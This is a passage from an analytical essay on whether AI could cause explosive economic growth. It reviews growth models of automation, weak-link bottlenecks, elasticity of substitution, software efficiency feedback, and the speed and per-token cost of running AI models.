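Output rises by about 7 percent in the first two years and by 75 percent in the fifth year alone. A forecaster with only the first two years of data could easily conclude that AI was an ordinary technology.

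Pay falls in the table because more workers share the same capital. If a person earns $65,000 a year at the start, pay drops to about $48,000 by year four. Nobody would then add an AI worker that costs $50,000 a year to run unless compute had become cheaper. By that point each unit of capital earns 74 percent more than at the start, so investors have good reason to build more. If capital had grown in step with the workforce, pay would be back at $65,000 and output would be 2.3 times its starting level instead of 1.7. The rate of 3.4-fold a year can therefore continue only if compute keeps getting cheaper or factories and equipment also expand quickly.

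The process can begin even if AI workers never become cheaper. Trammell and Korinek point out that if engineers can build machines that do every job at some cost, however high, then wages that rise with technology will eventually exceed that cost, and firms will start buying the machines. This makes full automation likely at some date, though it could be very distant.

Natural resources can't multiply in the same way. They earn less than 5 percent of income today, and Trammell and Korinek calculate what happens if land keeps a 5 percent share while machines replace labor. Before automation, output grows 1.5 times as fast as technology in the long run. Afterward it grows 20 times as fast, so technological progress of 1 percent a year gives growth of 20 percent. If land's share were 10 percent, growth would be only 10 percent. These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between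 land and everything else. With a lower elasticity, land would eventually stop growth, though Trammell and Korinek don't expect this soon, since humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground.

### One wave of immigrants or a continuing one

Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages dip and then recover once investors have built enough capital to equip everyone. If the newcomers have a different mix, pay may fall in the jobs they do best, but the total pay of the existing population rises because each group can specialize.

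The comparison with immigration is too reassuring in one respect, because robots compete with human workers for investment more directly than immigrants do. A factory owner who can buy either a robot or a better tool for a human worker may choose the robot, and as robots improve, more capital moves away from equipment that makes people productive. In Trammell and Korinek's example, wages then rise only if the technology people work with improves fast enough to make up for the loss.

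If 100 million highly skilled immigrants arrived at once, output would rise as they found homes and jobs, and some of them would have new ideas. If a tenth of them went into research, they would roughly double the world's full-time researchers. Even if that doubling were permanent, it would raise only the level of output, so growth would speed up for a while and then return to its old rate.

That reply to the optimists is correct about immigrants, and it would be correct about AI workers if companies stopped at 100 million of them. But the optimists expect the first 100 million to help pay for more. If their number grew 3.4-fold a year, there would be almost 1.2 billion after two years, an increase no immigration policy could match. Companies can support growth for a while by spending a larger share of the economy's output on chips, but that share has a ceiling, just as the share of Americans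 doing research does. Once it stops rising, further growth in the AI workforce can come only from higher output, cheaper compute and software that uses compute more efficiently.

### Compute as the scarce input

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, takes the growth of compute as given and works out the effects on output and wages. In his model, either a person or some amount of compute can do any type of work. The amount may be very large. For example, replacing a therapist's human touch might take an AI system that does far more work than the therapist. But the amount is finite for every job, and the supply of compute grows without limit.

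Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science. He thinks hospitality, the arts, judicial work and the work of academic economists may be supplementary. People can't remain the only ones doing a bottleneck task forever, because as everything else expanded, the task would become more and more valuable until automating it was worth any finite amount of compute. People might keep doing supplementary work because there are enough of them to do it cheaply.

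If all work is a bottleneck, output ends up as

output = v (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute that it would take to do the most demanding work that people can do, and v is the output from one unit of compute. Before automation, more compute is of limited use without more people. Afterward, compute and people simply add up, so output grows as fast as Q however many people there are. A shrinking population would no longer stop growth.

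Wages also depend on compute. A lawyer earns the value of the compute needed to replace her. If that compute could otherwise produce $80,000 of output a year, she earns $80,000, and her pay stays near that level however rich the economy becomes. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of automating it, since otherwise firms would automate it. Labor's share of income falls toward zero. Estimates of the brain's computing power run up to about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 10^28 for eight billion people. Restrepo puts the world's total computing capacity at about 10^21 today. If that capacity ever reached 10^30, labor would receive less than 1 percent of income.

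Even so, Restrepo finds that total wages never fall below their level before AI. A group of workers could move to a region without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market has to pay them at least that much on average. Hanson reached a much bleaker result because computers in his model keep getting cheaper compared with other goods, and wages fall along with computer prices. In Restrepo's model, a unit of compute keeps earning v, and software stops improving once it can do a job at some minimum cost. If software kept improving, the lawyer's pay would keep falling. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument about a region without AI also fails if workers need land or energy that AI companies can outbid them for, but he expects AI to expand the supply of such resources.

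The transition could be gradual if capable software exists but chips are scarce, because firms would first automate the tasks that take the least compute, and workers would have time to move to other tasks. It could be sudden if chips are plentiful but capable software doesn't exist yet. People whose work nobody can yet automate may then earn a large wage premium, which would disappear as soon as the software arrives.

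Restrepo then lets AI do research. Once science is automated, output grows at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of compute, where β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 3 and compute grows by 30 percent a year, output grows by 40 percent. That is explosive by the usual definition, but the growth rate stays constant. Davidson expects it to rise because his AI systems are paid for out of output: better technology makes each chip more productive, which pays for a faster increase in chips, which speeds up technology again. Restrepo's model excludes this feedback because it fixes the growth rate of compute in advance. The choice between the two models depends on how fast chip production can increase when spending rises, and growth theory offers little help in estimating that.

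### Software that adds workers

Better software can increase the number of AI workers without any new chips. If a new version of a model does the same work with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many sessions. Ord describes this with the equation

L = C A

where L is AI research labor, C is the compute that goes to AI research and A is the efficiency of the software. An older literature, going back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985, used the same idea. The workers here are AI researchers, and the ideas they produce are ways to make AI software more efficient. Putting CA in place of L in the equation for the growth of ideas gives

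growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

More efficient software has two opposite effects on further progress. It adds researchers, which speeds progress up by a factor of A^λ, and it uses up the easier improvements, which slows progress down by a factor of A^β. If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates even with a fixed number of chips. With λ = 0.75, a sixteenfold gain in efficiency doubles the growth rate if β = 0.5 and halves it if β = 1.

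The condition is hard to meet because λ can't be greater than 1. Among the estimates of β that Jones reviews, the one for computer chips meets it easily, while those for crops and for the whole US economy are far too high. The case therefore depends heavily on whether β for AI software is closer to the estimate for chips or the one for crops.

Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because it produces more AI workers of the same ability, not more intelligent ones. Companies could also use the extra research to make the models more capable, so he regards the equation as something of a lower bound on what might happen. But taken literally, the equation would overstate progress, because A becomes infinite at a finite date when λ is greater than β. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time between one AI system and the successor it helps build shrinks rapidly toward zero. If that time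 were always at least a month, efficiency could still rise faster than exponentially, but it would remain finite at every date.

The number of AI copies may matter less than what they can do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes efficiency gains as "analogous to population growth for automated researchers" and argues that a larger population is not enough. Equations like Ord's imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. In a model that divides AI research into many tasks, efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on the tasks AI can perform, and capability is the share of tasks AI can perform. The tasks left to people limit progress if only efficiency improves, while improving capability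 alone spreads a fixed stock of compute more thinly across tasks.

Tadepalli measures improvement in capability and efficiency by their returns, the number of times each doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates only if both returns exceed 1. The estimated return for capability, based on the growing length of the tasks that AI models can complete, is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency it is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerates without more chips or human researchers in 49 percent of simulations that draw each uncertain number at random.

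That figure mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving, since published estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerate, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which could stop the loop even if both returns are high. Still, the calculation makes the optimists' claim much easier to test, because better measurements of how much compute a fixed task takes from one year to the next would settle much of it.

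### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies the argument to research as a whole. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. AI systems' total cognitive labor is growing more than 500 times faster than humans', so once the two totals are comparable, the combined total will grow much faster than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

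The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about three a year, and improvements made after the main training add roughly another factor of three. Together, these gains are equivalent to increasing training compute more than thirtyfold each year. But these figures mainly measure how good the best models are, and there is no agreed way to convert a better model into a number of extra researchers.

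The equation for ideas gives a rough estimate of how many researchers it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. Suppose λ = 1, β = 3 and ideas are growing by 1 percent a year. Making progress ten times as fast means raising that growth to 10 percent a year, which requires ten times as many researchers at the start. By the end of the decade there would be 2.7 times as many ideas, and each further percentage gain would take 20 times as much work as before, so the world would need 200 times its original number of researchers. If AI researchers started at 1 percent of the human number and grew 3.4-fold a year, the combined total would be ten times the human number after about five and a half years and 200 times after eight. That growth is more than enough, provided that an AI researcher can fully replace a human one and that laboratories keep up. MacAskill expects laboratories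 to keep up much better in some fields than in others. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, while particle physics and drug development would still have to wait for slow or expensive experiments.

The best-known description of such a workforce comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He imagines an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. The chips that trained it could run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on separate problems or cooperate as people do. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and expected computing clusters to be large enough to run it by about 2027.

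In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay about AI's dangers, Amodei asks what a national security adviser should make of a new country of 50 million such geniuses. He writes that AI systems can work hundreds of times faster than people, but also that the country could take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. These figures are far apart, which suggests that the image is better as an illustration of scale than as an estimate. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the idea. Before the first essay, he had avoided writing much about AI's benefits, partly because he thought that AI companies that do so can sound like propagandists.

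He is more careful about limits than his phrase suggests. He writes that an air force needs both planes and pilots, and that more pilots help little once it runs out of planes. He thinks people should likewise ask how much a given project would gain from more intelligence, and what else would limit it. One limit he lists is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals don't grow faster when a scientist thinks faster, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Some fields also lack data. Particle physicists, for example, already have more theories than their accelerators can test. He adds that some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, that laws, habits and governments slow down even good ideas, and that computation takes a minimum amount of energy.

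Amodei nevertheless thinks that biology, the field he trained in, could move much faster. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of these discoveries tenfold or more. His evidence is that the same few people tend to make them and that many came years later than they could have. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He also believes that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another and that many groups could therefore pursue them at once.

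These examples are good evidence that some discoveries needed only someone to think of them. They are weaker evidence of how many more such discoveries remain, because nobody can list the ideas that researchers have missed, and a history of successes leaves out the projects that failed for lack of data or equipment. Amodei expects intelligence to be tightly limited at first and then to get around many of the limits, for instance by developing cell tests that replace experiments on live animals. He considers the key question to be how fast that would happen and in what order.

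## The case that the scarcest tasks will hold output back

MacAskill's century of progress in a decade and Restrepo's economy that grows as fast as its compute both require AI that can do every kind of work on which growth depends. Many growth economists expect people to keep doing some of that work for decades, and they argue that it will limit everything else. Kremer called this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although nearly every other part worked. Jones calls such parts and tasks weak links. He notes in his slides that making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong may do little good, because the other three can still break.

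Most jobs are chains of this kind. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better than they could. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more. Jones thinks this is because radiologists do much more than read scans, and faster reading makes the rest of their work more valuable. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car does the whole job.

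### Why the plentiful input earns less

The economist William Baumol made an older version of the argument in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did in 1800, while a factory worker's hourly output has risen many times over. Concert halls must pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Industries that improve slowly take a growing share of spending, and the whole economy's growth rate falls toward theirs.

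Suppose people spend half their income on goods and half on services, and always buy the two in the same proportion, whatever the prices. Productivity rises by 5 percent a year in goods production and stays flat in services. Overall productivity at first grows by 2.5 percent a year. After fifty years, goods take only 8 percent of spending and overall productivity grows by 0.4 percent a year, even though productivity in goods production is still rising by 5 percent.

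The general rule is

share of income = constant × (amount of the task / total output)^((σ−1)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution among tasks, a separate matter from how easily a machine can replace a person at any one of them. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so a task that becomes plentiful earns a smaller share. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase relative to total output cuts the share to a tenth. When σ is above 1, the share rises.

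Computers are the best test of this so far, because no other input has become plentiful so quickly. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that the share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The price of computers has fallen faster than their use has grown.

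A σ below 1 would produce that result, though the share also depends on how many tasks computers do. When a machine takes over a person's task, the machine's owner receives the income from it. The decline since 2000 therefore means that computers took over new tasks too slowly to offset their falling price. AI workers that could take over whole jobs might reverse the decline.

### When a third of all work becomes free

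Jones and Tonetti ask how much an economy would gain if one group of tasks became free and unlimited while the output of every other task stayed the same. The answer is

new output / old output = (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1))

where s is the group's share of costs. The free tasks no longer limit anything, so output depends only on the remaining tasks, whose share of costs is 1−s. The table gives new output as a multiple of old output.

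| σ | Free software (2% of costs) | Free cognitive labor (one third) | Everything free except 5% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 5.1 | 160,000 |

Software makes up about 2 percent of US output, so at σ = 0.5 unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Labor earns about two-thirds of income. If half of that pays for work that could be done remotely on a computer, an unlimited free supply of such work would raise output by 50 percent at the same σ. That equals about twenty years of ordinary growth, which is a large gain but surprisingly small for an unlimited supply of every remote worker's skills. At σ = 0.8 the same change would multiply output fivefold, and at σ = 1 the gain would be infinite.

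The formula leaves out what displaced people do next. If AI did all the cognitive work, accountants and programmers could move to the tasks that still hold output back. At the extreme, if they were as productive there as whatever does those tasks now, the gain would be 125 percent instead of 50 at σ = 0.5, and 78 percent instead of 19 at σ = 0.3. An accountant who became an electrician would be less productive than that at first, so the true gain would lie between these figures, and closer to the higher one after people have had years to retrain.

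Weak links also make losses much larger than gains. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) quotes figures from Jones and Tonetti in which a tenfold improvement in tasks worth 1 percent of output adds less than 1 percent to output, while a tenfold deterioration in the same tasks cuts it by 68 percent. In November 2026, a new router at one radio facility in Arkansas flooded the US aviation network with data and grounded flights nationwide, whereas a better router would hardly have made any flight faster. Jones worries that AI's harms could therefore arrive before most of its benefits, since someone using it to hack the financial system would need to break only one link.

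### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly AI might remove weak links by first measuring how earlier machines did so. They start from growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more machines and labor can't explain. In US private business, it averaged 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023.

A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine becomes the cheaper way to do a task. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterward, because machines keep improving at the task and people hardly do. A college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate was in 1950. This gives

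productivity growth = growth common to all tasks + machines' share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Jones and Tonetti estimate that each year machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did. This left more labor for each remaining task, which at σ = 0.3 added 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percentage points, to yearly growth in the productivity of labor. Measured growth was 2.3 points, which leaves about −0.1 for people getting better at their tasks and every other improvement. Nearly all of the 1.2 percent must therefore come from machines. Machines' share of income averaged 35 percent, so they must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the computer industry the gap was 9.5 points.

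This gap depends heavily on one unusual measurement. Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI system that searches and summarizes sources, list the tasks each industry has always needed and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, the gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement heroic and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

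They also calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared, or 57 percent if σ is 0.1. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, put automation's contribution at around half, so the share is far from settled. But if their account is right, making machines better at what they already do gives little growth unless they also take over new tasks.

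### Slow and fast futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Research in the model also has weak links. They set λ to 1 and β to 3, so ideas get harder to find at the rate measured for the whole US economy. Population grows by 1 percent a year, and people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

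They run the model at two speeds. In the slow version, machines improve as quickly as they have across private business. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. The results have changed from one draft to the next.

| Version (2026) | Slow: income above trend in 2040 | Slow: income above trend in 2060 | Fast: growth in 2040 |
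|---|---|---|---|
| January draft | 4% | 19% | |
| March draft | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| Jones's May slides | 4% | 15% | 13.0% |

The slow path has stayed slow throughout, and a gain of 4 percent by 2040 would be hard to notice without knowing what growth would otherwise have been. On the fast path in the May slides, growth reaches 7.3 percent in 2030, and income is 3.2 times its trend level by 2040 and 23.5 times by 2050. In the March draft, income on the fast path becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income means the model no longer describes a possible economy, but the model takes decades to reach that point, which shows how much weak links delay even very fast automation.

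Growth in the distant future depends on whether people keep any essential tasks. If 3 percent of tasks always need them, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines take over every task at some date, growth explodes. On the slow path, growth looks the same in both cases for about 75 years, so nobody could use growth statistics from the next few decades to tell them apart.

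There is also a middle case, in which the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. Here the outcome turns on the strength of the feedback from output to research and back, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. As long as Φ is below 1,

long-run growth of income per person = Φn/(1−Φ)

where n is population growth. The slow version has a Φ of 0.95, so income eventually grows 19 times as fast as population, or 19 percent a year if population grows by 1 percent. If population stopped growing, income growth would fade to zero, as it does in the older theory without AI. Above 1, growth accelerates without limit even with a constant population, and the fast version has a Φ of about 2.

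The slow economy is therefore close to the threshold. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, Φ passes 1 when machines initially take over 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks a year, barely more than the 1.7 percent they estimate for the past. Their case for gradual change covers only the next several decades and leaves the long run open. In the published version of his essay, Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually removes almost all weak links. He wrote it before he went on leave from Stanford in June 2026 to work for Anthropic, so his employer had no stake in either conclusion.

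Other economists reach a similar view of the next 10 to 15 years without relying on this model. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but still consider economic growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline than 10 percent. They ask readers to think first about income levels. Annual growth of 4.7 percent doubles income in 15 years, and 16.6 percent multiplies it by ten. Double-digit growth would require AI to spread quickly through the whole economy and accelerate research, firms to invest and find customers, and cyberattacks to do little damage. People would also have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI makes cheap, which Baumol's argument gives reason to doubt.

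### Whether the past sets the pace

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts most of this reasoning but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, so the disagreement is about when that happens. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can apply what they learn in one task to another. Their examples of tasks likely to need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and sitting up with a confused dementia patient. McCluskey expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and he thinks AI will by then outdo people at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

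He is right that the model's starting speed of automation comes from the past. The model lets automation accelerate, but even in the fast version, machines start by taking over only about 4 percent of the remaining human tasks a year. His own forecast requires automation to move much faster than it has in the past. If people still do 19 percent of tasks, cutting their share to 1 percent in four years would require machines to take over about half of the remaining tasks each year.

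His main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of the computer tasks that AI models can complete. He assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern, but so far the cost of robots is evidence against that assumption. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks, and that this share would take 40 years to reach 10 percent if robot prices keep falling at their past rate. That projection also extrapolates from the past, so a sudden fall in robot prices would undermine both it and Jones and Tonetti's slow path.

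Coey (2026) adds in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that AI could change research itself. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, new ideas may not get harder to find as quickly as they used to. If it helps them choose better experiments, adding researchers may speed up progress more. The model holds both effects at their historical values. It also has a single stock of ideas for the whole economy, so it can't represent AI research that speeds up further AI research while other fields lag behind. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

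### Working around a weak link

Coey's best objection is that the model leaves out how businesses respond when one task holds everything up. In the model, every new idea improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, but in a real economy scarce tasks earn high returns, so inventors have a strong reason to work on them. As AI makes other work cheaper, the reward for automating the remaining tasks grows, which is also why Restrepo thinks people can't remain the only ones doing essential work forever.

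A large reward doesn't guarantee quick success. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the US defense research agency, held a race for them in 2005, even though driving is a huge market and many companies have worked on the problem. Work aimed at the scarcest tasks will probably make progress faster than it is in the slow path, but nobody has yet measured how much faster.

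Coey also proposes adding digital workers to Jones and Tonetti's model as a separate input that investors can increase. But capital in the model already grows with investment, and it replaces people perfectly at any task where it costs less. Digital workers would therefore speed up growth only if they were better than existing machines at the tasks that people still do.

Firms can also stop needing a task. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks and count each invention as a better way to do one of them, as when the tractor replaced the ox at tilling the soil. But many American farmers now control weeds with herbicide and don't till at all, and an online shop needs no one to run the cash register. When people redesign a product to eliminate a weak link, σ is effectively higher than a fixed list of tasks would suggest.

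### How stable is σ?

The gains in the table depend heavily on σ, which no one has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily capital replaces labor. Those estimates should be a ceiling on σ, because they also capture the effect of machines taking on new tasks. One survey of such studies finds an average of 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. The March draft uses 0.3, but the figures Neely quotes fit 0.2, which McCluskey also attributes to the paper. Jones and Tonetti released another version in November 2026.

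All of these estimates come from ordinary price changes. If the price of cognitive work fell a thousandfold, people would have years to seek out substitutes that nobody has yet had a reason to try. A σ of 0.5 may therefore fit the next few years well but understate the gains over thirty. Without full automation, however, σ would have to be much higher to support the most optimistic forecasts. Even at 0.8, free cognitive labor would bring a one-time gain, multiplying output by about five, and further growth would need another source.

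### Tests for an approaching singularity

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed ways to check whether an economy is nearing a singularity, a point after which growth accelerates without limit. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, cites his paper as the detailed economic treatment of the question. His tests follow from the rule about income shares. If computers and software can easily replace other inputs, people should spend a growing share of their money on them as they get cheaper. Capital's share of all income should rise toward 100 percent, and productivity growth should speed up. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

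More recent figures are mixed. Capital's share of US business income rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, as the singularity story requires, but growing market power could have the same effect. The share going to computers fell over roughly the same period. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, sees signs of gains from AI in the same national statistics after a large upward revision.

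The income share of computers is the most useful of these numbers to watch, because the two camps expect it to move in opposite directions. If compute keeps getting cheaper and its share still rises for several years, machines are taking over human tasks faster than weak links are lowering machines' income. The present boom in data centers doesn't settle this, because investors' spending on computers doesn't yet show how much computers earn.

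Wages are another indicator. If weak links dominate, wages should rise for nurses, electricians and others whose work AI can't do, while everything else gets cheaper. If McCluskey is right, those wages should start to fall around 2030, as robots get cheap enough to compete. Economists could also track the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, preferably by observing workplaces instead of asking a language model. A rate well above 4 percent would mean even Jones and Tonetti's fast path is too slow.

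Forecasts for the next decade differ largely because nobody has good measurements of this kind. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.7. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that they use the same formula with different inputs.

Growth figures will take longer to show which camp is right. Moll and Imas have bet that US income per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033, but they would win on both Jones and Tonetti's fast path and their slow one. Growth in 2030 would be more informative, since it is about 7 percent on the fast path and still close to 2 percent on the slow one.

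## How fast an AI worker runs and what speed costs

Faster AI workers could relieve some weak links even if their number didn't grow. Amodei put AI's speed at roughly 10 to 100 times a person's. Current models write at about that pace, but their speed advantage is much smaller over a whole job.

### One token at a time

A language model processes its input differently from its output. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* analyzes both stages for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The chips process all the input tokens in parallel and store intermediate results for each one, so they don't have to reprocess the text later. An ideal rack would process an input of 8,000 tokens, or 6,000 words, in about a thousandth of a second, while a person would need about 25 minutes to read it.

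Writing is slower because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips have to move the model's parameters from memory to the processors. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, so moving them takes at least 0.87 milliseconds at the rack's top speed of 576 terabytes a second. The arithmetic for one user's next token takes far less time, so the processors are mostly idle.

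Serving many users together produces more tokens for each wait for the parameters. Once the parameters reach the processors, the chips can compute the next token for every user in the group, and the users split the cost of the chips' time. But each step takes longer in a larger group, because the chips have more arithmetic to do and must fetch each user's stored results.

Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 test runs and found that chips in real racks reach only about 30 percent of their top memory speed and 65 percent of their top computing speed, and that each step takes an extra 5 milliseconds. With these corrections, the formulas give roughly the following results for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

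| Users sharing a rack | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the rack | Cost per token (cheapest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 400,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 105,000 | 4 |
| 100 | 124 | 12,400 | 32 |

Cutting the group from 10,000 users to 1,000 makes text appear 2.6 times as fast and each token four times as expensive. Cutting it further to 100 makes each token another eight times as expensive but adds less than 20 percent to the speed, because by then the fixed delay takes up most of each step.

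Speculative decoding gets around part of this limit. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions in a single step. Epoch AI estimates that this triples writing speed for a group of a given size, as long as the processors have spare capacity, which they do when serving small groups. Longer inputs reduce the number of users who can share a rack before its total output stops rising. On an ideal rack, that number is about 870 when each user has 8,000 tokens of input, but only 130 when each has 25,000, which is more typical of agents.

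### What companies charge for speed

AI companies now sell speed as an option. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, has a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The table compares its prices with those of other recent models, including two from OpenAI that appear in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

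| Model, November 2026 | Normal price per million tokens (input / output) | Fast price (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | |

If a session of Fable 5.2 writes 100 tokens a second without a break, its output costs $14.40 an hour. In fast mode, at 250 tokens a second, it costs $72 an hour, which is five times as much for 2.5 times the text. Hanson assumed that an em's thoughts would cost the same at any speed, but on today's chips an AI worker's thoughts cost more when it runs faster.

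How these speeds compare with a person's depends on what the person is doing. Adults typically type about 40 words a minute, speak about 150 and read about 240. For AI models, a reasonable lower bound is 35 tokens a second, the speed Epoch AI assumes users will accept. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Mercury 2 as the fastest model, at 939 tokens a second, and HyperNova 60B as the second fastest, at 436. Neither is a leading model, so the leading models all wrote at less than 436 tokens a second.

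| Activity | Tokens per second | Time for 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 0.9 | 4 hours |
| Person speaking | 3.3 | 67 minutes |
| Person reading | 5.3 | 42 minutes |
| AI model at 35 tokens a second | 35 | 6 minutes |
| HyperNova 60B | 436 | 31 seconds |
| Mercury 2 | 939 | 14 seconds |

A leading model therefore writes 10 to 130 times as fast as a person speaks, close to Amodei's range. Its advantage in reading is much larger. In a blog test, *Streaming TTFT Benchmark* (Ganglani, 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon took 290 milliseconds to process the whole input and produce its first token.

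### Why tokens per second are a poor measure of thought

People think faster than they speak, and much of their thinking doesn't happen in words. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) equates human thinking with about 10 words a second, four times the speed of speech. On that assumption, a model that writes 100 tokens a second, or about 75 words, thinks about 7.5 times as fast as a person. The 10-word figure is a convention, since nobody knows how many tokens are equivalent to a human thought.

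Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same task. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra roughly matched Claude Opus 5 on a set of coding tests while using a fifth as many tokens. If both models generated tokens at the same speed, GPT-6 Astra would finish generating its output in a fifth of the time.

More tokens also don't always bring better work. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a change to a program is good enough for its maintainers to accept, Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 a task at its "high" effort setting. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token, but at its maximum setting it averaged $12.82 a task for nearly the same score. Franzen also reports that Fable 5.2 averaged $44.70 a task at its own maximum setting and scored lower than at the setting just below it. Comparing only speed and price per token would not reveal these differences.

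### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

An AI company with a fixed number of chips has to choose between running more copies of a model and running each copy faster. Dean worked out the two extremes for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. He assumed a 10-trillion-parameter model, which takes up 5 terabytes of memory, running on 1,000 specialized chips of a kind that might exist in 2027.

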